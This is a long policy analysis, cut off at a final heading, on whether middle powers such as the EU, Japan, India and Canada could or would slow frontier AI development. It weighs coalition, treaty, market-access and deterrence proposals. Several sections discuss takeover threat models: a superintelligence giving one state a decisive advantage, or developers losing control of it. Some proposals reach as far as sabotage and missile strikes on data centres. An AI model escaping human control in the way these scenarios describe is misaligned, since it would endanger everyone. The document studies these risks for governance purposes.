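# Whether middle powers will slow AI development, and whether incentives or ideology drive them

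## Middle powers, and what slowing AI would mean

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence. Other states buy it, regulate it, supply parts for it and will live with its effects. Some people hope the stronger of these other states will slow the technology before humans can no longer control it. Others expect them to compete for a share of it. The two sides disagree about what these states want, what they are able to do, and whether governments are driven by material gain and loss or by convictions about what is right.

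### Which states count

A middle power is a state other than the United States or China with significant economic, diplomatic or technical weight. Writers on AI usually mean the members of the European Union, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, South Korea, India, Australia, Brazil and the Gulf states, but the lists vary. Adam Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The AI Balance of Power*, names the EU, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea. *Capability club*, from the think tank the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), omits the Gulf states and adds Australia, Britain and Canada. Neither list includes Russia, though it arguably fits the definition.

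Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what "middle power" means. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to competing criteria. Some scholars classify states by material and military capability, others by regional influence, conduct in multilateral institutions, or how a country's diplomats describe it. Conduct is an awkward criterion here because if a state must be a good multilateral citizen to qualify, then "middle powers support international rules" is true by definition and doesn't explain why they would.

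People who study AI policy mostly follow the analyst Anton Leicht, who uses the term more narrowly, for the most advanced economies outside the two leaders. Schwab and colleagues object that this excludes Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in their sample. By their definition, an AI middle power hosts no frontier developer but can affect how companies deploy their models through its market, regional influence or rule-making. (A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time.) They set the threshold for a frontier model at more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training, as a 2025 Californian law does. By published estimates, Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada are both below it.

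This definition is useful because it groups states by a problem they share. Each has to govern "models built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax". But one large training run by Mistral would take France out of the category, which seems an odd reason for a country to stop being a middle power.

### Who has the computers and the models

Developers train frontier models on clusters of many thousands of specialised chips called GPUs, so the location of those clusters is a fair guide to who can compete. According to Segal, the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15 per cent. ECFR likewise puts the two countries' combined share of supercomputing capacity at around 90 per cent. In The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, Nicolas Miailhe, who co-founded a group that convenes governments and laboratories on AI safety,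 puts the EU's share at about 5 per cent. If these figures are comparable, the UK, Japan, South Korea, India, Canada, the Gulf states and all other countries share the remaining 5 per cent. All these figures are second-hand and rough, and the shares may have changed considerably in the eighteen months since May 2025.

Counts of models are even less reliable. Segal credits the United States with 40 notable models in 2024, China with 15 and Europe with 3. ECFR credits the United States and China together with 73 "cutting-edge" models that year and the rest of the world with 13. Neither text defines "notable" or "cutting-edge", and a simple count gives a modest European release the same weight as a flagship from OpenAI. The order of the countries is not in doubt, though, and neither is the order of their budgets. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, according to Segal,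 while the EU's programme of AI "gigafactories" comes to €20 billion.

### AGI, superintelligence and decisive advantage

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost all cognitive work. Many leaders of frontier laboratories believe models will keep improving predictably as developers add data and computing power. Segal writes that if they are right, superintelligence could arrive in three to five years, though he notes that other researchers are more sceptical.

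Since September 2026, President Trump has urged people to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and his officials now use "SI" for all AI, including ordinary chatbots. An American statement about "superintelligence" may therefore refer to AI in general rather than to AI that far surpasses human abilities.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every other state. In the usual account of how AI might confer one, a laboratory uses its best model for AI research. That work produces a better model, which does the research faster, and the laboratory's lead grows with each round. Segal concludes that the middle powers would then never catch up. He adds that a firm with superintelligence could launch cyberattacks or devise new weapons to seize power. Nobody knows whether development will go this way, but a state with no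 frontier laboratory has reason to care about the possibility, because any winner could impose its will on that state.

### Five acts that go by one name

Slowing AI means delaying the most capable systems worldwide. Most AI laws that parliaments pass instead regulate how people use AI domestically. Even under this definition, slowing AI covers at least five actions, some of which would slow only the state that takes them.

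A government can forgo a frontier project of its own, but this does not slow the leaders. By Schwab and colleagues' threshold, no developer in their twenty jurisdictions had reached the frontier by July 2026, so abstaining would not remove a frontier developer from the race. The abstaining state would only fall further behind. Its motives would also be hard to judge, because ECFR thinks catching up is probably too expensive for any one middle power, and a government that stays out may do so because it lacks the money. The exception would be a pooled project of the kind ECFR recommends. If that project would have grown large enough to become a third contender, declining to start it would at least avoid adding to the pressure on the other two.

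Market-access conditions are rules that a developer must meet before it can sell in a country or bloc. Whether they affect the leading developers depends on whether compliance requires changing the model or only the paperwork. Schwab and colleagues report both sides. Christoph (2026) holds that the EU's data-protection law spread abroad because firms had to rebuild their systems to comply, and then had no reason to keep a weaker version for other markets. An AI company can sell the same model everywhere and provide more documentation in Europe than elsewhere. Iradukunda (2025) replies that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for safety measures in the model itself, which makes one global standard cheaper than a version for each market.

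Even if Iradukunda is right, a condition on sale does not restrict training. A laboratory can finish its model, use it in-house to speed up its research and delay the European launch. The leading laboratories would then lose some revenue, which may or may not delay their next model, while customers in the regulating state would certainly have to wait. Few governments have gone even this far. Outside the EU, none of the twenty jurisdictions legally requires developers to have their models evaluated.

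Middle powers could slow AI more directly by withholding supplies. Some host firms that perform steps in chip production which others cannot soon replace, and a ban on their exports could hold up new data centres in the leading countries. The length of the delay would depend on how quickly the customer found a substitute, as America's restrictions on chips for China illustrate. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that China was ordering few of the best Nvidia chips it may still buy while it builds up its own chip industry, which he thought "probably many years behind". Trump said that if America does not sell China chips, "they'll make them themselves". Bessent has an interest in saying that the controls work, but both men could be right, since the restrictions could delay China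 now and make it more independent later.

Whether cutting off supplies slows AI also depends on which country loses them. A ban aimed only at China slows the runner-up but not the leader, so it does not slow AI in the sense defined above. Some middle powers are currently siding with the United States on this issue. On 15 November, India and eight other countries joined it in a declaration on sensitive technologies and secure supply chains, according to Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'*.

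A treaty binds only the states that join it. If Brazil, Canada and Japan promise one another never to train a superintelligence, the laboratories in California and China can carry on as before. Such a treaty could delay the leaders if they signed it too. If they did not, its members could agree to close their markets to outsiders and stop supplying them. Acting together would keep members from taking the business that each gives up, a problem for any state that tries either measure alone. Schwab and colleagues doubt that middle powers acting individually can write binding treaties that constrain frontier laboratories. They see more scope in building the machinery around such agreements.

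Sabotage means damaging a data centre, its power supply or a model, by hacking or by force. It would delay the developer it hit for as long as the repairs took. A middle power would have to attack both leading countries repeatedly, because crippling only one would leave the other in the lead, and both are nuclear-armed and much stronger than it is. No government would announce such a policy, so the lack of public statements is weak evidence that none is planning it.

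### Incentive and ideology

Incentives and ideology can lead to the same action. An incentive is a gain or loss attached to an action, which another state or a change in circumstances can alter. Ideology is a set of beliefs about what is right, or what a nation is for, that people hold even when acting on those beliefs leaves them worse off.

A middle power might ban exports of a machine that chip factories need because a larger state threatened it with tariffs, or because its ministers believe that nobody should build something people cannot control and accept the lost sales. The decree would have the same wording in both cases, so an observer would learn the difference only when the terms changed. If the larger state dropped its threat, a cabinet that was only avoiding tariffs would have no reason to keep the ban, while one acting from conviction would keep it, at least until voters tired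 of the economic losses. Real governments mix the two motives, and their ministers have every reason to describe a deal made to avoid tariffs as a matter of principle.

### The two leaders and their laboratories in late 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the American laboratory Anthropic, resigned over what he saw as the industry's disregard for the danger that AI could wipe out humanity. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on industry and government to pace frontier development. According to Miailhe's summary, Amodei wants outside evaluators embedded in the laboratories, capability thresholds and a path to shared standards. By 14 September the leaders of OpenAI and other companies had also made commitments, which a panel of experts assessed in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and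 humanity* (2026).

These promises come from competitors, and Miailhe complains that nine of the twelve leading companies already have thresholds for extra caution but move them when competition intensifies. The White House showed little interest in making the promises binding. In late September, Trump said he was reluctant to introduce new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

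On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. On the same day, President Lula of Brazil called for regulation, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework to manage the risks.

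Trump has been more accommodating with China. Later that week he and President Xi Jinping agreed to open a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, and to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Bessent, who leads the American side, said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. He warned in the same speech against illusions about their differences, The Straits Times reported. Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad.

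The presidents met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, and then held talks with Vladimir Putin. On AI, Bessent reported an agreement that no major military operation should start without human involvement. This extends a November 2024 understanding that the two governments would not delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails, the two of us", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details. Analysts quoted in The Standard's *Trump's personalized diplomacy hits its limits with 3-way summit* (2026) were unimpressed with the summit as a whole, and the article found no sign that the gaps over AI had narrowed.

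So far, none of this has delayed a frontier model. Keeping a human in the chain of command limits only how armies use AI, and a hotline does not restrict AI development or use. The guardrails might slow development, but they have not been written yet. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

For the middle powers, the most important words in Trump's announcement of the guardrails may be "the two of us". A day earlier he had told Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The most likely explanation is that he will consider rules he makes with Xi but refuse rules that others make for him. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports that Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, had just told the same gathering that the lack of global governance on AI was an "enormous risk". Trump's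 remarks on 20 November were also bad news for states that would rather share in the AI boom than restrain it. He said he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the United States, and announced penalties for those that try.

Three questions follow for these states: whether they would choose to slow AI, whether they could when almost all the computers and laboratories are elsewhere, and whether incentives or ideology would drive their decision. A country might benefit from a delay but be unable to cause one, or be able to but decline because its government would rather have the data centres. Motive matters to the first two questions because outsiders can change what a government stands to gain or lose much more easily than what it believes.

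## The view that middle powers have reason to stop superintelligence

Perhaps the most detailed case that middle powers should want to stop superintelligence comes from Conjecture, a London AI safety company, and ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit it. They argue that a middle power that cares only about its own security fares badly no matter how a race between the superpowers ends. Their first paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), describes what would happen if governments failed to coordinate. Their second proposes an agreement that middle powers could begin without the United States or China.

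### How a race would end

The main variable in the first paper's model is how good a country's best AI is at AI research. The paper assumes that once AI has taken over the slow steps in that research, the leader's advantage can only grow, and that the leader can turn it into overwhelming military power. Each superpower then has a reason to reach that point first and to put state resources behind the attempt.

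On this view, a race between superpowers to build superintelligence will probably end in one of three ways. One superpower may gain a decisive strategic advantage and dominate the world permanently. Its developers may instead lose control of the AI, and humanity would then die out or never regain power. Or the superpower that is behind may attack while it still can. An attack is more likely if progress is easy to predict or the leader cannot hide its programme, because its rival can then see that it is going to lose. Openness usually helps arms control, but in this model it makes war more likely unless an agreement comes with it.

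A middle power suffers from a war or a loss of control along with everyone else. If one superpower wins outright, the middle power keeps its independence only as long as the winner allows.

Conjecture and ControlAI doubt that any middle power could stop superintelligence on its own. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay AI programmes by refusing to supply them, but Conjecture and ControlAI expect the superpowers to build domestic supply chains in "a handful of years". A middle power with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but a red line for AI research is hard to draw precisely, and a government can't carry out a nuclear threat gradually.

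Other writers have similar fears. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs, and warns that some leaders may turn to preventive action. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that if superintelligence could defeat a superpower's armed forces, a state that lost control of its own would face an enemy of that strength, so the case for racing is also a case against it. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all these papers reason from the possibility that superintelligence would be militarily decisive and could all be wrong if it wouldn't be.

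Conjecture and ControlAI find it harder to predict what would happen if progress stalled before AI could automate AI research. Weaker AI might still undermine nuclear deterrence, concentrate power by putting huge numbers of people out of work, or help someone manipulate democratic electorates. Middle powers would lose diplomatic weight if American or Chinese companies automated their economies. These are real worries, but a ban on superintelligence is not the obvious remedy. A minister worried about foreign AI companies might prefer to subsidise a domestic one. So the argument for stopping superintelligence depends on governments finding the fast scenario likely enough to plan for.

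### The Vassal's Wager

A middle power that can neither win the race to superintelligence nor stop it can still ally with one superpower and hope that it wins, a strategy Conjecture and ControlAI call the Vassal's Wager. The strategy works only if the patron develops superintelligence before its rival, keeps control of it, and avoids a major war on the way. Even then, Conjecture and ControlAI write, the ally would have "absolutely no recourse" if the patron chose to ignore its sovereignty.

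Suppose, for illustration, that the patron has a 60 per cent chance of finishing first, an 80 per cent chance of keeping control if it does, and an 80 per cent chance of avoiding war. The chance of all three is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 38 per cent. If there is also an 80 per cent chance that the winner respects its ally's sovereignty, the wager succeeds about 31 per cent of the time. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and they affect one another, since a patron that hurries to finish first will probably take less care over control. Even a wager with poor odds can be the best option available, so before rejecting it, a government would also need some idea of how likely the alternative is to work.

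The ally could try to obtain a binding promise beforehand. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the possibility of such a deal between the superpowers themselves, in which the United States and China agree that whichever wins will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A guaranteed 20 per cent of all power and resources is the same expected share as a 20 per cent chance of getting everything, and most governments would prefer the guarantee. The deal has to bind both sides in advance, because once one of them has superintelligence, it no longer has any incentive to share. A middle power has less to bargain with than China, because it has no real chance of winning to give up in return. It can offer help during the race, but the winner won't need that help afterwards.

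Chatham House, a London think tank, is less pessimistic about such alliances. It points to the United Arab Emirates, the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American programme of AI data centres. The UAE gave up the goal of full technological independence in return for access to advanced American models and a place in the American data-centre network. Chatham House considers it "a valued partner, not a vassal state". That may be fair while the UAE has capital and energy that American companies want. But President Trump's announcement on 20 November that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad shows how much even a valued partner depends on American decisions. If he applies the rule to the data centre in Abu Dhabi, the UAE could lose much of what it bargained for before anyone has built a superintelligence.

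### What the coalition would do

The second paper from Conjecture and ControlAI proposes a way for middle powers to avoid the wager. Member states would accept a verification framework, a set of limits and checks that let each member confirm that the others are not building superintelligence, and would press everyone else to accept it too. The paper takes the verification measures from other proposals and focuses on the pressure on non-members.

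Members would first apply pressure through trade, by controlling exports of AI-related hardware and software and restricting imports of AI services from countries outside the agreement. The proposal cites the treaties on chemical weapons and nuclear proliferation as precedents. With the United States outside the agreement, the import restrictions would affect the American models that members' businesses use, so they would hurt members as soon as they took effect.

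Penalties would then escalate as a state or company pursued riskier research outside the verification framework, from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation.

The agreement would also have members declare the most dangerous AI research an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, so that they could claim a right to use force in preemptive self-defence. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers have long disagreed about whether a state may strike before an attack occurs. Treating work in a data centre as an armed attack would stretch even the reading that permits striking first. Coalition members could adopt that interpretation, but the United States and China would not have to accept it, and both could treat a strike as an act of war.

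Finally, the agreement would set red lines in advance and attach to each a countermeasure that all members would apply at the same time. Outsiders would know what to expect. Any retaliation would fall on the whole coalition, and the United States can hurt Canada with tariffs far more easily than it can hurt thirty economies at once.

One critic of the proposal objected that the United States, instead of retaliating against the whole coalition, could approach members separately and make it attractive for each to leave early. One of the authors replied that this was a good point, said there had not been time to address it in the first version, and suggested very heavy penalties for leaving. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, praises the paper's honesty about what stopping the leaders would take, but sees "great rewards for defection".

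### The entry threshold

The agreement would take effect only when its signatories account for at least 20 per cent of both world GDP and world population. Until then, a government could sign without imposing sanctions and see which others were willing to join. Conjecture and ControlAI consider the threshold high enough for the signatories to put real pressure on a superpower, yet low enough to reach without a superpower signing.

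The second claim can be tested with simple arithmetic. This report's own calculation uses IMF estimates of 2025 GDP at market exchange rates (about $117 trillion worldwide) and UN estimates of 2025 population (about 8.2 billion). Signatories would therefore need a combined GDP of about $23.4 trillion and about 1.65 billion people.

| Signatories | GDP ($ trillion) | Share of world GDP | Population (million) | Share of world population | Both tests passed? |
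|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, UK, Japan, Canada and South Korea | 33.5 | 29% | 735 | 9% | No |
| The same, plus the United States | 64.1 | 55% | 1,080 | 13% | No |
| The same without the United States, plus India | 37.6 | 32% | 2,200 | 27% | Yes |
| EU and India only | 25.2 | 22% | 1,910 | 23% | Yes |
| EU, UK, Japan, Canada, South Korea, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil | 37.9 | 32% | 1,730 | 21% | Yes |

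*Own arithmetic from rounded IMF and UN estimates for 2025.*

The EU, the UK, Japan, Canada and South Korea easily pass the GDP test but have less than half the people they need. They are about 910 million people short. Adding the United States would not close that gap, but India alone could. Without India, they would need all four of the next most populous countries outside the two superpowers (Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil) or a larger group of smaller countries.

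The EU and India could activate the agreement by themselves, but they would only narrowly meet the GDP threshold and would miss it if Italy stayed out. The choice of GDP measure matters less for the richer group of the EU, the UK, Japan, Canada and South Korea. They still have roughly 22 per cent of the world total when GDP is adjusted for price differences between countries, so population remains the harder test for them.

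In practice, the plan depends heavily on India, whose government signed the American declaration on secure supply chains on 15 November. India could still join a coalition against superintelligence, but the signing gives little reason to expect it to embargo American AI soon. Other populous countries may be no easier to recruit. Nigeria or Pakistan, for example, would have to give up cheap access to foreign AI because of a danger that other countries are creating.

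The threshold counts signatories, which makes it easier to reach than if it counted ratifications. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University, which keeps a database of 128 arms control agreements, notes that 25 of the Arms Trade Treaty's 143 signatories have yet to ratify it. The centre regards domestic politics as the main constraint on such agreements, since somebody at home must be willing to bear the burden of keeping them. A coalition could reach 20 per cent in signatures even though several parliaments had not approved the sanctions.

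Neither test measures control over chips. A coalition of the EU and India would include the Netherlands but not Japan, South Korea or Taiwan, and it would probably have less influence over data centres than a smaller group of countries with the right chip factories.

### Why a superpower might join

Conjecture and ControlAI expect the coalition, once formed, to grow because each new member raises the economic cost of staying outside. They think the superpowers could eventually stop racing and join. Suppose Europe, India and Japan are members, and the United States and China are not. If China joined, it would add its sanctions to theirs, and the United States would face most of the world economy alone. The United States could do the same to China. Each would therefore worry that the other might join first, and if one did, the other would have a strong reason to follow.

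This reasoning works only if isolation would stop the holdout. A superpower that joins has to abandon its own race, and if its rival endures the sanctions and builds superintelligence anyway, the one that joined loses everything it was competing for. The paper acknowledges that a superpower which believes superintelligence is within reach may accept enormous temporary losses for a chance of total victory, and that more extreme measures might then be necessary. This is why it calls for the agreement to be in place early. But if the laboratory leaders in Segal's account are right that superintelligence could arrive in three to five years, it may already be late.

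The two papers' arguments are also in tension. Middle powers have a reason to join because superintelligence might let its owner dominate the world. A superpower that believes this is unlikely to stop because of an embargo, and it is unclear whether any sanctions could outweigh so large a gain. The economic part of the plan therefore works best while middle powers believe this and superpowers do not. But the superpowers will probably be convinced first, because they have nearly all the leading laboratories.

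### Safety as a condition of sale

Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr ask for much less. In a Project Syndicate commentary, which PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises, they propose that middle powers combine their markets and admit only AI companies that meet common safety requirements, including compulsory testing before release and independent audits. Governments could also pool money for safety research, share testing facilities and set up a common system for reporting incidents. LaForge and Orr want the governments to agree on a joint agenda, with red lines for frontier development, before the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

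They name India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU members as possible participants. By the same IMF and UN figures, that group has about 29 per cent of both world GDP and world population, so it would pass both tests set by Conjecture and ControlAI. Without India, its share of world population falls to 11 per cent.

This version needs fewer assumptions. A government can support it without believing that superintelligence would lead to extinction or world domination, as long as it thinks companies shouldn't sell powerful models that no outsider has tested. It also doesn't need either superpower to agree. It works only if the combined market is valuable enough that laboratories comply instead of leaving, and if participants resist offers of early access in exchange for weaker rules. It also achieves less, because laboratories could still train and use models that they are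 barred from selling. The red lines could go further, but LaForge and Orr would have to persuade governments to enforce them against training as well as sales.

More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for closer coordination and an international AI agency, according to PYMNTS. This is only weak evidence that they would accept restrictions, because a leader can support an agency without deciding whether it should inspect laboratories and report violations or mostly publish guidance.

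In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, among them world leaders and Nobel laureates, called for an international agreement on red lines for AI by the end of 2026, as Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) reported. One of the organisers later said the text did not focus on extinction because most heads of state and organisations would have refused to sign. The organisers wrote about losing meaningful human control instead. This was probably good campaigning, but it means a signature doesn't show that a leader accepts the premise on which Conjecture and ControlAI rely.

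### A larger role for France and Britain

Another proposal, the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, would have France, the UK and the EU lead an effort to put most of the world's frontier computing power in a few monitored sites under an international organisation. The organisation would develop advanced AI there under close supervision and pause if it could not make the systems safe. A minority of member states, perhaps 30 per cent, could vote to switch the computers off. The strategy would slow superintelligence and place it under joint control, but would not necessarily prevent it.

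Under this proposal, Europe's largest economies, or even just Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, would start a coalition and combine their positions in the chip supply chain. France and Britain would make their nuclear forces harder to disable, for instance by adding French land-based missiles. They would also announce, in deliberately vague terms, which developments might lead them to intervene. Intervention would begin with market restrictions and could escalate to cyberattacks, sabotage and, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres.

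The strategy's proponent argues that a French strike on an American data centre need not lead to nuclear war, since Ukraine has hit targets inside Russia without provoking one. The comparison is not very reassuring, because Ukraine was already fighting Russia, whereas France would be attacking the most powerful member of its own alliance. The threat could work as deterrence only if a French president were convinced of the danger and convinced that Washington believed the warning.

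The strategy's author is less worried about timing than Conjecture and ControlAI, and expects a country with AGI to need more than three to five years to gain a decisive military advantage, because nuclear forces are easier to preserve than to disable. That would give France time to react, but it also weakens the claim that the first country to automate AI research has effectively won. The author thinks France is unlikely to start applying such pressure until AI does a substantial part of AI research, and is unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm.

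### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that has long warned about superintelligence, has drafted an agreement that the United States and China would lead, rather than middle powers. Members would track AI chips, verify how their owners use them, and cap the computation that a developer may use to train a model. Because better methods can produce a stronger model from the same computation, members would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using current AI systems.

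MIRI's researchers think a coalition could deter and detect outsiders without every country joining, if it controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Control of these is a more relevant test of its strength than GDP or population. By Segal's figures, a coalition led by the United States and China would start with about 90 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance. Middle powers would then mainly have to stop developers from moving to their territory.

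The two drafts are compatible. Conjecture and ControlAI suggest using several of MIRI's articles as the verification framework that their own coalition would press others to join. MIRI's draft avoids having to coerce a superpower, but it requires both superpowers to agree to stop, and MIRI admits that the political will does not yet exist. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) is slightly more hopeful. It argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium, and that although the room for one looks limited now, there are signs of change.

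### From interest to action

Even if Conjecture and ControlAI are right that most middle powers would be safer if nobody built superintelligence, these states may not try to prevent it. Their governments would first have to believe the argument, and many may not have considered it. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a 2026 call for proposals worth about $10 million, lists "recognizing the stakes" first among the projects it will fund. The foundation would be unlikely to fund that work if it thought governments already understood the danger.

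Even a government that believes the argument may prefer that others act on it. It would benefit from a successful coalition whether or not it joined, but the members would face the American tariffs. The population threshold protects a government from acting too early, but if it joined, it would still face the tariffs later.

One co-author has conceded that the coalition proposal needs "deep buy in" among middle powers about the dangers of superintelligence, since more superficial motives could be easy to break. The co-author thinks it would be difficult to tempt a government that expects its state to be dismantled by the United States even in the best outcome. Such a government would be acting on material interests and need not have any ideological objection to superintelligence. But no trade deal could compensate a country for its own disappearance, so the belief would hold up under pressure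 much as a conviction would. A government that thought the risk was, say, one in a thousand would be much easier to buy off.

Some writers share the fear but recommend responses other than stopping superintelligence. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* favours a modest collective effort that avoids confrontation with either superpower and keeps dependence from turning into subordination. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, imagines the United States producing 99 per cent of world GDP after superintelligence, with middle powers "left in the dust". It advises the democracies among them to help America beat China, and to use America's need for them to bargain for a share.

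## The view that middle powers will seek access and advantage

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, takes the prospect of very powerful AI as seriously as Conjecture and ControlAI do, but he thinks middle powers will do better by securing access to it than by trying to stop it. In his view, no foreign government can steer American or Chinese labs, and any that tries will use up influence it needs for other things.

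### Leicht's case against steering from outside

Campaigners have tried to influence American developers through other countries. They have lobbied for safety laws in the EU and the UK, urged governments to press Washington, looked for supplies that a middle power could threaten to withhold, and sought signatories for a treaty. Leicht thinks all these efforts rest on the mistaken idea that campaigners can use a middle power to influence American development, and he counts conditions on sale among them. Such conditions in practice regulate development if the market is too valuable to leave and a company must change how it builds its model to sell there.

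His main example is the EU's AI Act. He concedes that the safety chapter of the code of practice is an effective way to apply the Act, but he doubts that the EU will enforce the code once it becomes a real burden, because American developers can ask their government to intervene. That would leave the disclosure requirements, and he is unsure how much they add to what SB 53, a Californian law, already requires. He is harsher about the call for red lines at the UN, which he thinks most of the powerful people in AI haven't heard of.

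Leicht expects outside regulation to get harder. He argues that it works best when mid-level officials write the rules before politicians take much notice, as happened with the EU's data-protection law. Companies then build their procedures around the law, and it survives later opposition. AI rules now attract political attention from the start, because governments treat AI as a strategic matter and the White House watches closely for foreign rules that affect American technology companies. Leicht doubts that even a Democratic administration would encourage Europeans to regulate those companies.

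The attempt also causes problems at home, because a safety campaign asks a government to use scarce bargaining power with Washington for the benefit of the whole world, and ministers who think in terms of national interest will notice. Leicht complains that safety advocates in Europe have been slow to support new data centres and frontier models there, partly because a European laboratory might join the race. These advocates then lose influence on matters where their expertise would be welcome, such as defending against AI-assisted crime. In the United States, their opponents can dismiss safety rules as "European-style".

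This is an experienced observer's judgment, and he offers no polling or interviews to support it. The American part is also slightly out of date. The heads of American laboratories asked for a slower pace in September 2026, which made it harder to present the idea as a European import, though Trump still rejected it.

The last argument for this view is that any member of a coalition to stop AI could defect in return for a deal with Washington. In *The Moonshot* (2026), Leicht describes a similar risk for a coalition formed to build AI. America might offer the UK large data-centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls, and he asks whether anyone could count on Britain to refuse. A coalition to stop AI would be at least as vulnerable, because it would have no product to offer members who stayed.

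Leicht opposes a pause, so he is not a neutral judge of feasibility. He called one "bad policy and worse politics" in March 2026, and has said in an interview that an equal slowdown would hurt America more than China, because America has staked more on AGI while China is catching up in chips and AI adoption. He may still be right about what Washington would tolerate. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), by Leicht and Singer, describes the conditions for a slowdown, all of which start in the United States. The industry would have to agree on what "paced" development means and how to check compliance, probably by placing outside evaluators in the laboratories. The government would then have to remove legal barriers to coordination, make the rules binding on companies that held out, and eventually extend the approach to other countries. Leicht thinks Congress is unlikely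 to act in time.

### The coalition's reply

Conjecture and ControlAI have a reasonable answer to the point about defection, spread over several parts of their proposal. The temptation to defect that Leicht describes is strongest for a government that acts alone or has just joined a weak group. Under the stopping agreement, members impose sanctions only once the coalition is large, and they all do so at the same time. Members that leave could face heavy penalties. Acting early also helps, because Washington has less to offer by promising access to American models when a country's businesses depend on them less.

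This reply depends on how likely a government thinks it is that a foreign superintelligence will end its country's independence, as an invented example shows. Suppose a coalition member would lose the equivalent of ten years' GDP if that happened, and its departure would reduce the coalition's chance of success by two percentage points. If its government puts the danger without the coalition at 50 per cent, staying is worth 0.02 × 0.5 × 10, or a tenth of a year's GDP. Few trade deals would match that. If it puts the danger at 1 per cent, staying is worth only 0.2 per cent of a year's GDP, and a decent offer of tariff relief and data centres could persuade it to leave.

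Penalties for leaving would help in the second case, but the remaining members would have to impose them on a friendly country that now had American protection. A large coalition also has a drawback, because one departure matters less and members can more easily convince themselves that their own will do no harm.

MIRI's *The Coalition* argues from historical examples that a grave enough danger can unite even rivals. Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan, and the United States and Iran fought on the same side against Islamic State in Iraq. The paper argues that governments would make great sacrifices to cooperate with rivals if they thought superintelligence as serious a threat as the Nazis. They probably would, but in each of those cases the enemy was already taking territory, and superintelligence doesn't exist yet. The examples show that rivals unite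 once they can see the threat, which may be too late for an agreement meant to take effect before the threat appears.

So the reply deals fairly well with Leicht's point about defection among governments that are already convinced. It doesn't show how they would become convinced or address his point about credibility at home.

### Cornered chip suppliers

Leicht does allow that some middle powers might try to halt AI if it damages them badly enough or shifts enough power to its developers. Those with strong positions in the semiconductor supply chain would have real leverage. Using it would be "economically suicidal", he writes, but they might feel they had no other choice.

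Leicht's *The Awareness Gap* describes in more detail how this might happen. The Netherlands or the EU could block exports by ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print advanced chips. A large group of countries could adopt rules that slow the spread of AI, leaving developers with less foreign revenue and investors with less reason to fund the next model. States already inclined to conflict might sanction laboratories or sabotage data centres.

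If a middle power became desperate, the cause would be economic. The United States can tax its AI companies and use the money to support people who lose their jobs. A middle power could lose the same kinds of jobs to a foreign company that it can't easily tax, without receiving enough of the technology to make up for the loss. It could then have little to lose from slower AI development.

Leicht means this as a warning about instability, not a recommendation. But it brings his view closer to the coalition proposal, since both allow that a middle power might try to stop AI out of self-interest. The proposal calls for middle powers to act early, out of fear of what superintelligence might do, whereas Leicht's cornered government would act late, after the damage, and probably with weaker allies and less money. His account also implies that the United States could prevent such an attempt by keeping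 its suppliers prosperous and connected.

### Davidson's two stages

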